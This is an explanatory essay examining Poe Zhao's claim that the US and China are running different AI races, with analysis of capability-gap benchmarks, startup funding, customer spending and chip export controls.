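# Poe Zhao on US–China AI Competition and the Capability Gap

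## What Zhao has written, and the case against a single AI race

Poe Zhao is a Beijing-based technology analyst who explains Chinese technology to a global audience. Zhao founded two publications, Dailyio in Chinese and Hello China Tech in English, which cover how AI, robotics, semiconductors and electric vehicles spread in practice. Zhao's fullest statement on AI competition between the United States and China is *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, an essay published on 12 February 2026 in AI Frontiers, an online publication for expert commentary. Zhao argues that US companies lead in model capability while Chinese companies lead in putting AI to widespread use, and that startups in the two countries behave differently because they face different investors, infrastructure and customers.

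A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The capability gap is the difference between what the best US and the best Chinese models can do. Analysts often express it as the number of months between a US model reaching a given score and the first Chinese model reaching it. Deployment is the use of AI in ordinary work by firms and consumers, as distinct from building more capable models. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers need for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a request. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, and companies price their models by the token. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while companies with closed models sell access to them.

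Many people in Washington see all this as one race. In the version that took hold under the Biden administration, the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people in nearly all areas, gains lasting dominance. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from spring 2026, the American fear of losing dates from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Several of President Trump's advisers later doubted that AGI was close and defined winning differently. For David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, winning meant that the world ran on American technology.

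### The argument of the essay

Zhao begins with the January 2026 Hong Kong stock market listings of the chip designer Biren and the model developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax, and treats them mainly as evidence of business strategy. US startups "build around abundance" by raising huge sums, using the money to buy time, and pushing the frontier. Chinese startups attracted about a twelfth as much private investment in 2024 and have less infrastructure for training frontier models, so they try to progress through efficiency, targeted deployment and choice of market.

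Zhao considers whether the state or the big technology companies could make up the difference. Chinese authorities supply money, partly through guidance funds (government funds meant to steer investment into favoured industries), but much of what these funds commit goes unused. Giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba can afford to operate at scale, but Zhao thinks that demand varies too much between regions and industries for a few giants to capture all of it, and that startups can hold the niches.

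AI companies in the two countries also make money differently. US startups sell capability itself, usually by subscription. Chinese consumers expect chatbots to be free, so companies there earn money from business use of their models, cloud services and advertising. Chinese firms also spend far less on software than American firms do. Many Chinese startups therefore sell institutions a package of installation, customization and responsibility for the result.

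Zhao traces three business choices to these constraints. Developers design models that are cheap to run. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is a Mixture-of-Experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Some consumer companies go abroad from the start, as MiniMax did with its companion and role-play apps. Chip designers such as Biren build for inference and leave frontier training to others.

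Zhao argues that the same pressures force Chinese startups to find valuable uses sooner, which speeds up deployment in factories and logistics. Chinese firms adapt open models to the problem at hand while US firms wait for better ones. Lighter compliance requirements also make purchasing faster. Because Chinese vendors more often sell a complete working system, their customers build AI more deeply into their operations.

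Zhao's central claim is that "progress" has two meanings. The US keeps its edge in frontier capability, with Chinese models about seven months behind (also the average lag that the research group Epoch AI has measured since 2023), while China may be ahead in deployment across the economy. Zhao first writes that China leads in widespread deployment, but a few lines later writes that it "may be ahead" and that its strategies are gaining faster only "in specific layers". The weaker version is the safer reading, since the essay's examples come from manufacturing and logistics, not from the whole economy. Zhao also suggests that the best evidence on the Chinese startups over the following six to twelve months would be falling inference prices, the mix of consumer and business revenue, contract renewals, and overseas sales of consumer products.

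Zhao uses "races" in the essay's title but writes very little about a race, and the word does not occur in the body. Zhao names no politician, executive or commentator who believes in a single race and rebuts none of their arguments. Zhao's case rests on offering deployment as a second measure of success, without saying how much it is worth relative to capability. Someone who thinks that the first country to build AGI will dominate everything else can therefore accept every fact in the essay and still believe in one race.

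Zhao makes no argument about AI safety or export-control policy either. Leaving out export controls matters more for the thesis. Zhao writes that infrastructure for frontier training is scarcer in China but doesn't explain why. One large reason is that the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. If part of the Chinese "environment" is a barrier Washington imposed to stay ahead, the two strategies are not simply responses to separate economies.

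### The newsletter and the podcast

Zhao's own publication used more combative language in 2025. Two of Zhao's September posts, published three days apart, had "Chip War" in their headlines, and a third presented Alibaba's investment plan as "China's Answer to Silicon Valley". The notes to five July and August 2025 episodes of Zhao's *Hello China Tech Podcast* use similar language. An episode on robots contrasts an American "moonshot", in which private labs spend billions on a perfect general-purpose machine, with Chinese "market warfare", in which companies sell good-enough robots now and use the revenue and data to improve them. Apart from the military vocabulary, this is close to the February essay's contrast between plentiful money at the frontier and early sales under pressure. The notes also recommend two posts with "AI War" in their titles. One is about Chinese giants spending billions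 to acquire users, so the "war" there is largely between Chinese companies.

The essay doesn't mention export controls, but a whole episode is about them. The US stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then reversed the ban three months later, in July 2025. The episode notes describe those three months as a protected market for Chinese chipmakers, and Nvidia's return as a test of whether those companies can compete without protection. The publication was clearly aware of how American policy shapes Chinese strategy.

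All of this is weaker evidence of Zhao's opinions than the signed essay. The notes name Alex Chen and Marcus Thompson as hosts of two episodes and link to a statement on the use of generative AI in production, so they count as the publication's summaries, not Zhao's spoken words. A headline shows little more than a choice of vocabulary, and the same caution applies to a subtitle from October 2025. Reletter's directory page for *Hello China Tech*, which still carries Zhao's earlier byline, Saipo Zhao, lists a post on China's "State-Engineered AI Boom" with the subtitle "China's AI boom is now driven by state capital, not venture markets." In the February essay, state money only softens a shortage. Both can be true if the state is the largest investor but still invests too little, though they give quite different impressions of who is in charge.

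Zhao's remarks to the press have been about business. In early 2026, the journalist John Liu quoted Zhao in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Zhao said Chinese companies release open models because these models cut costs for developers, bring customers to cloud providers, and help startups attract developers quickly. Zhao did not address whether there is a race in the quotation.

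### Others who reject the single race

The idea appeared before Zhao's essay, under almost the same title, in Grace Shao's *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race*, written for AI Proem in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. Shao writes that American companies expect to profit from the model itself, so they spend heavily on proprietary systems in the hope of reaching AGI first, while Chinese companies expect to profit from applications and give models away to speed up adoption. Shao traces the difference to chips, capital and distribution, which differs because Chinese users do most things inside a few apps such as WeChat. Unlike Zhao, Shao says outright that this is not a race, and puts chip controls first among the causes.

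Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, reached a similar view in March 2026. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, meaning AI in cars, phones, robots and other devices. Shao insists that the market, not the state, produced the Chinese approach, while Chan gives policy a large part, citing the "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy and the place of robotics in the latest five-year plan. Zhao's essay is closer to Shao on this. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, leaves open whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity.

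Chan also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say Chinese labs have distilled their models, meaning that the labs used the models' outputs to train their own. Chan thinks this explains only part of Chinese efficiency, because the labs have also published innovations of their own. But to the extent that distillation does explain it, cheap Chinese models depend on expensive American ones, and progress in one "race" contributes to progress in the other, which makes the two harder to treat as separate.

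Transformer's article is about the people who promote the race, a subject Zhao does not cover. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, ran a website, paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the AI Action Plan. Motives are hard to prove, and the article acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. Its evidence about China is more useful for judging Zhao's argument. The Chinese government's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize compute, which a serious state-led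 AGI project would need. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research organizations that the article describes as shaping the Biden administration's policy.

Other writers start from the same contrast as Zhao and conclude that the race is closer than Americans think. TIME introduced Campbell's *How China Caught Up on AI* (2026), published two weeks before Zhao's essay, with the message that China's bet on scale, speed and adoption may prove decisive "in the AI race". In *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the Foundation for American Innovation complains that Americans judge the race by their own standards of benchmarks, data centres and AGI timelines, and predicts that they will be surprised. A second measure can therefore change who seems to be winning without showing that there is no single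 race. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan says the US has the advantage if everything comes down to compute and the race to AGI, and whether it does is the real point of dispute.

### Are the two strategies converging?

The most serious objection to Zhao is that the difference is already fading. Shao made this argument in AI Proem's *AI Strategy Convergence* in late October 2025, more than three months before Zhao's essay appeared. American investors had begun asking AI labs about products and returns. Microsoft had added its Copilot assistant to consumer subscriptions, and OpenAI had started running other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, much as WeChat does with its mini programs. Chinese companies were finding they could not build the next generation of apps without a top-tier model, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to artificial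 superintelligence. Shao also saw Chinese firms paying for AI coding tools, which narrows the contrast between customers who pay and those who don't.

Chinese lab leaders often talk as if they were behind in the same race as the US labs, which would be odd if they were running a different one. Liu reported that a central question at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 was whether a Chinese company could overtake the US leaders within three to five years. Justin Lin, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance below 20 percent and complained that US companies were pouring compute into next-generation research while Chinese labs were "stretched thin". Zhao treats the listings of Zhipu and other startups as a sign of a separate strategy, but Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap "may be widening".

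In June 2026 Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said that China needs an organization dedicated to AGI. In the same speech, which Zheng and Liao reported for the business news service Yicai in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'*, he wanted the organization to rest on products that generate value as well as on foundational technology and exploration. He also criticized the Chinese industry's attention to leaderboards and put practical usefulness above rankings, so his call for an AGI organization was not clearly a conversion to the American goal. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Asia Society's account of China's World AI Conference, reports that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work". A lab using that definition can pursue AGI and deployment as one project.

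Zhao's causal claim holds up fairly well here. Lin's complaint is what one would expect if scarcity, rather than preference, keeps Chinese labs from spending like American ones. The distinction between the two measures also holds, because a country can lead in deployment and trail in capability whatever its companies' aims. The title's stronger suggestion, that companies in the two countries want different things, does not hold up. If constraints explain the difference, more chips in China or less patient investors in America would shrink it. Zhao's own premise also counts against that suggestion, because once AI moves from demonstrations into production, American companies face the same pressing questions of what useful work costs and who will pay for it.

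The objection is strongest in foreign markets. Zhao's example of a Chinese company thriving abroad is MiniMax, whose entertainment apps don't compete directly with American productivity tools. But by the time of the 2026 conference, according to Asia Society, foreign demand for inference had become the main source of growth for Chinese labs, because general-assistant use at home brought in little money. Selling inference means selling access to a model, which is the product Zhao associates with American startups.

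## How far behind Chinese models are, by benchmark scores

Zhao's claim that the US leads in capability has held up well since February 2026, but the seven-month figure for the gap is out of date. By December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind on a broad index, though on other tests during the year the gap was six to eight months.

Zhao cites no source for the figure, but it probably comes from Epoch AI, which calculated the same average lag using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The individual lags ranged from 4 to 14 months.

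### From test scores to months

No single benchmark can track AI for several years, because good models soon answer nearly every question on it correctly. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models across several years by setting the best result in each period to 100, which allows comparisons within a period but not between periods. Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from exam statistics called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty δ and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α(θ − δ)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI uses the values that best reproduce all the known scores, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark.

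The lag in benchmark scores depends on which American model is used for comparison. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, scores 141.00. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 passed it with 141.75 on 28 May, 117 days later, a lag of just under four months. But o3-mini wasn't the best American model at the time. OpenAI had released o1 six weeks earlier, on 17 December 2024, and in a later Epoch table it scores 142.67, more than the updated R1. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed that score on 25 July 2025, 220 days after o1 came out, a lag of about seven months.

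The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for the updated R1 is 139.03 to 143.81. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers roughly four months of progress. A difference of a month or two between estimates may therefore mean nothing.

An average over three years also doesn't show how the lag changes. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, released between September and December 2025, all scored about 145, short of the 146.76 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December, o3 was seven and a half months old. Zhao's figure was therefore a fair description of the lag in the winter when the essay appeared, though the lag has varied over time.

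### Estimates after Zhao's essay

DeepSeek released V4, a model optimized to run on Huawei chips, in April 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the fellows Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt both wrote that V4 fitted existing estimates of a seven-month American lead, though neither measured the gap again. McGuire added that the gap may be widening, because American firms use AI to speed up work on their next models, and cited as evidence the large gains of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over their predecessors. Those gains show that the frontier was advancing, but not that Chinese labs were advancing more slowly. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind.

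A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a gap of about eight months. CAISI (2026) tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, from cybersecurity to mathematics, and combined the results using a simpler form of item response theory. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas on the tests DeepSeek chose, it matched American models that were two months old. CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

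The Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model came third on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called K3 "a true frontier model" and expected it to bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1.

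*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) shows how much the measured gap between Chinese and US frontier models depended on the index. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary score calculated from early results. Agent tasks and short coding problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

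Moonshot narrowed the gap again with Kimi K3.1 Pro, unveiled on 23 October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to compare models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The lag is 52 days if counted to the October announcement instead, and by 3 December it had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

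Dborin, the founder of an AI company, made a prediction in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, which discussed a chart of the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On that day, however, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Published | Source | Models behind the frontier | Measure | Lag |
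|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own set of tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | ECI | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
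| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

The measured gap depends most on which tests are used. In CAISI's results, V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public science and mathematics questions. It scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96 on one science test, and both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private programming test, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and also finds a larger gap on private tests, where open models are 8 to 10 months behind, than on public ones, where they are 4 to 6 months behind. Private tests are better evidence of general ability because developers can tune a model for a test they can see, and its questions can leak into training data. However, outsiders can't easily check private tests.

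Estimates differ on whether Chinese models are further behind on cybersecurity than they are overall. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Jaeho Lee and Barry found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier, a longer lag than Epoch's general average. But CAISI found that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on cyber and only one from December 2025 on all tests together. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 four to seven months behind on cyber, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages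 open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Many of these figures describe open-weight models, a group that only partly overlaps with Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, compared with the seven-month average for China. The lag may be shorter partly because some of the best open models used to be American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, by Raschka's method. Open-weight comparisons also leave out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max. The distinction matters less now that Chinese labs lead in open weights. The best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

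All the measurements compare models that companies have made available or announced. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* attributes much of K3's apparent success to American labs holding back their best models. The release of the stronger Fable 5.1 by the start of September gives this some support. But Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, and nobody outside the labs can compare them with the American ones.

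The same article estimates how long Chinese models will take to reach the American frontier, which is different from how long ago American models were at the Chinese models' current level. It projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its launch. They may get there sooner, because the article puts Mythos Preview and Fable 5 about level on the ECI, and K3.1 Pro has already beaten Fable 5 on the Progress Index. But this is only weak evidence, since Artificial Analysis's other index was much more favorable to K3 than the ECI was.

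Benchmarks also miss much of what matters in use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice and expected it to usually lose to the top closed models. One measure closer to real work rates tasks by how long they would take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used such data from the research group METR and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

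### What a month measures

Months are a poor measure of the gap when the frontier changes speed. In early 2026, Epoch put open models four months behind on average, with an average gap of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the usual 14 points a year, American labs would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. So the lag may have fallen from seven months to four more because the frontier sped up than because Chinese models got closer to it. This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different models and periods, but later scores also suggest a faster frontier. Fable 5 scored about 160 in the summer, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, a normal year's progress in about five months. If the frontier keeps moving at that speed, a three-month lag could mean a larger difference in ability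 than a seven-month lag did when Zhao wrote.

A lag in months can also come from how Chinese labs get training data, rather than from worse research. In AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, Grace Shao reports an explanation from people in the industry. An American lab pays perhaps $10 million for expert-labelled training data and gets one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese labs then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million and use it to refine a base model, often one DeepSeek has released openly. On this account, the lag is mostly the time it takes to get the data and run the training. Shao presents these claims as unverified and notes that Chinese labs' technical reports also describe a lot of original engineering.

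If the account is right, Chinese models should catch up fastest in skills they can learn from such data, like using software tools, and more slowly where progress depends on better base models. K3's results fit this prediction, since it is strong in agent tasks and weak in hard mathematics. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had concentrated on the skills that popular benchmarks test.

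## Why Zhao thinks the two countries diverged: money, customers and chips

Zhao thinks the two countries diverged because Chinese startups have less capital than American ones, customers who spend less on software, and fewer chips for training. These differences are real, but the evidence that they made Chinese companies behave differently is much stronger for chips than for capital.

### Capital

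Zhao writes that private investors put $109.1 billion into US AI startups and about $9.3 billion into Chinese ones in 2024. These figures match the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives totals for 2025 and growth rates since 2024, which together imply almost the same 2024 figures.

| Period | US private AI investment | Chinese private AI investment | Ratio |
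|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2024, total | $471.4 billion | $119.4 billion | 4 to 1 |
| 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 12 to 1 |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |

The gap Zhao describes is therefore fairly new, and it nearly doubled in a year. Very large deals account for much of the recent growth. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, more than three times what private investors put into all Chinese AI companies that year. The US also had 12 times as many newly funded AI companies as China, so the gap isn't limited to the largest deals.

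The index counts venture capital and similar private deals. It leaves out public offerings, such as the Hong Kong listings that open Zhao's essay, and doesn't account for Chinese state funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion Chinese AI companies raised privately from 2013 to 2025. Adding the two would cut the American lead since 2013 from almost 6:1 to about 2.4:1. The sum is rough, because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both figures, but it suggests that private investment alone greatly overstates the difference in funding.

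Zhao accepts that the state makes up part of the shortfall and gives three examples. The first is Big Fund III, a national fund with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). According to Leia Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, it is meant to increase production of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The fund helps model developers only indirectly, and only after the chips are made.

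Computing vouchers, Zhao's second example, do reach small AI companies. Local governments issue them to cover part of the cost of renting computing time. Zhao says they cover up to 80 percent, which matches Shanghai's programme. That programme has a budget of 600 million yuan ($84 million), according to Tom's Hardware. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, explains that this can pay for training a small specialized model or running an existing one, but not for training a large general-purpose model. Zhao doesn't mention model vouchers, which many cities and provinces also issue to help companies buy access to existing models. So governments have funded some of the emphasis on deployment that Zhao attributes to scarcity.

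The third example is guidance funds. Zhao cites Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for a "disbursement rate" of roughly 50 percent, meaning that about half the committed money reaches companies. The main figure in CSET's study, *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), is the share of their target that the funds had raised by early 2020, which was 43 percent (4.76 trillion of 11 trillion yuan). That figure doesn't measure how much of the money was invested. The study does support Zhao's broader point that much of the capital sits idle. It cites a 2018 government spot check of provincial venture funds, which found that one in six had never made an investment. It also cites a 2018 report that only about a quarter of guidance fund investments were in companies at the seed or start-up stage.

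This evidence is old, and the state has since become much more important to young companies. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024. In January 2025 the government set up a 60 billion yuan fund for early-stage AI companies, and less than a year later it set up a 100 billion yuan venture fund for several priority industries. These figures support the October 2025 subtitle listed by Reletter more than they support the February essay. The subtitle credits the boom to state capital, while the essay gives the state a minor part. But the state's share was so high partly because private investors had left, and venture fundraising in 2024 was the lowest in almost a decade, so the figures don't show that Chinese startups have plenty of money.

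Both governments helped drive foreign investors away. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 to roughly 20 percent in 2023. Wang attributes the decline to tensions between the two countries, which an American order restricting investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies then made worse. In the same years, Beijing tightened the rules on the products that had supplied much domestic private funding and cracked down on its own internet companies. Recent policy caused much of the low foreign share, though Zhao reports it as a feature of the Chinese environment.

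Wang also explains how financing could push startups towards early sales, which Zhao asserts but doesn't explain. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a revenue target or a deadline for going public. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Local officials, who change posts every three to five years, also want results before they move on. A founder under these pressures has good reason to sell something soon, even after raising a lot of money.

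China's largest technology companies are under less financial pressure. Zhao puts ByteDance's 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at an estimated $21 billion, while Stanford HAI's figures put OpenAI's spending on compute that year at $16.3 billion. The two aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI mostly rents its capacity. ByteDance also planned to spend $14 billion on Nvidia chips alone in 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years, or about $18 billion a year. OpenAI's infrastructure plan, Stargate, has a target of $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The American companies still have far more to spend, but a comparison limited to startups leaves out the Chinese companies best able to compete with them.

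### Customers

In the US, ChatGPT Plus launched at $20 a month, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot starts at $10. In China, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has always been free, and Baidu stopped charging for Ernie 4.0 in April 2025, after DeepSeek made its own model free. Zhao attributes the difference to Chinese consumers having lower incomes and never getting used to paying for software subscriptions. The South China Morning Post likewise wrote in February 2026 that reluctance to pay for subscriptions had long held back China's software industry.

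The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because most Americans don't pay either. According to the summary of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), most generative AI tools are free or nearly free to US consumers, who by early 2026 were getting an estimated $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid. But the American companies also have a minority of users, and many businesses, willing to pay a great deal. The index's chart of annualized revenue shows $25 billion for OpenAI, $19 billion for Anthropic and $53 million for Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. Stanford HAI describes these estimates as directional, but the gap is too large for any plausible error to close.

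Chinese consumers may also expect free AI because rich companies keep giving it to them. According to the notes to an August 2025 episode of Zhao's podcast, ByteDance was spending about 1 billion yuan ($140 million) a month to attract users to Doubao, with no clear way of earning it back. In under five months at that rate, it would spend as much as MiniMax raised in its Hong Kong listing. A startup can't easily charge for a chatbot when it has a competitor like that, whatever its users' habits. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen app overtook Tencent's Yuanbao after a promotion involving bubble tea. On this view, AI is free because of competition among giant companies as well as low incomes, and prices could rise if those companies stopped giving it away.

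The giants can afford free chatbots because they earn money elsewhere. The podcast notes describe Tencent as the successful case. It used AI to improve its advertising, and its advertising revenue grew by 20 percent in the second quarter of 2025. China's National Data Administration says the country now processes 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024 (Fortune, 2026). But Wang writes that competition among Chinese developers cut the price of model access by more than 90 percent, so revenue must have grown far more slowly than token use.

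Zhao's evidence on business customers is a comparison of software spending. The World Intellectual Property Organization estimates that 2024 spending was $368.52 billion in the US and $61.8 billion in China, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Zhao divides each total by the number of employed people and gets about $2,284 per worker in the US and $84 in China, or 27 to 1. The ratio is larger per worker because Zhao's figures imply that China has about 736 million workers, 4.6 times the 161 million in the US.

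The 6 to 1 ratio compares the size of the two markets, which is what matters to a startup deciding which country to sell in. The 27 to 1 ratio is more relevant to what a company can charge per user, but it is misleading even for that, because it counts every farmer, builder and street vendor as a possible software user, and China has far more of them. If only 300 million Chinese workers had jobs that called for business software, spending would be about $206 for each of them. Much of the difference also comes from China being poorer. Relative to GDP, which was roughly $29 trillion in the US and $19 trillion in China in 2024, American spending was about four times as high. That gap is much smaller than 27 to 1, but it is still large and supports Zhao's claim that software is harder to sell in China.

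Zhao uses the spending gap to explain why Chinese startups sell complete packages to institutions. This is plausible, but selling packages may also cause part of the gap. When a Chinese customer pays for a complete project, the accounts may record much of the price as services or equipment, which would make software spending look low.

### Chips

The American export controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling China its A100 and H100, which were then the standard chips for training large models. Nvidia responded with weaker versions, including the H800 and later the H20. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the H20 isn't among Nvidia's best chips but is very useful for inference. The Emerging Technology Observatory's digest *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026) reports that Washington reversed its ban on the H20 and then, around the turn of 2026, also eased controls on the more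 powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue.

Beijing caused some of the scarcity itself. In September 2025 it banned certain Nvidia chips, and local governments began cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, as Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reported. Data centres needed the subsidy because the Chinese chips use more electricity. Wang reports that, despite the scarcity, many Chinese data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. China is short of advanced chips in large, well-connected clusters, not of data centres in general.

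Chinese chipmakers face "two walls," according to the notes to a July 2025 episode of Zhao's podcast. One is software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a company that changes chips has to rewrite and retest code that already works. The other is a lack of access to the most advanced chip fabrication. Jarod Wang, who works for a chip design firm in Shenzhen, likewise told NPR (2025) that AI software is geared to foreign chips and that China can't buy high-end chipmaking equipment.

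Zhao wrote in the subtitle of an October 2025 newsletter post that Chinese AI companies were rallying around a new programming language but that "Nvidia's moat remains intact". The language was apparently TileLang, in which a programmer describes the calculation and a compiler works out how to run it on a particular chip, which need not be Nvidia's. China AI Dispatch, a small newsletter, reports that TileLang cuts one kind of program from more than 500 lines to about 80, and that DeepSeek released V3.2 in both TileLang and CUDA versions. Nvidia launched a similar tool two months after Zhao's post.

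DeepSeek V4 was a bigger test of both walls. Huawei's newest chips could run it within hours of its release, so a leading Chinese lab had got past the software wall, at least for inference. It is less certain whether DeepSeek also trained V4 on Huawei chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it did. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), from the city government's website, gives a narrower account based on the technical report, in which DeepSeek had verified one method of spreading the model across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. DeepSeek may well have done some of the training on Huawei chips, but neither report establishes how much.

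The change was slow and expensive. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates a report by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that V4 came late partly because DeepSeek had to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Other companies are making similar efforts. Epoch AI (2026) found a ByteDance job advertisement that prioritized people with experience of Huawei's Ascend chips and chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker. Zhipu said in its own advertisement that it had trained an image generator entirely on Chinese chips, though that is a smaller achievement than training a frontier language model on them.

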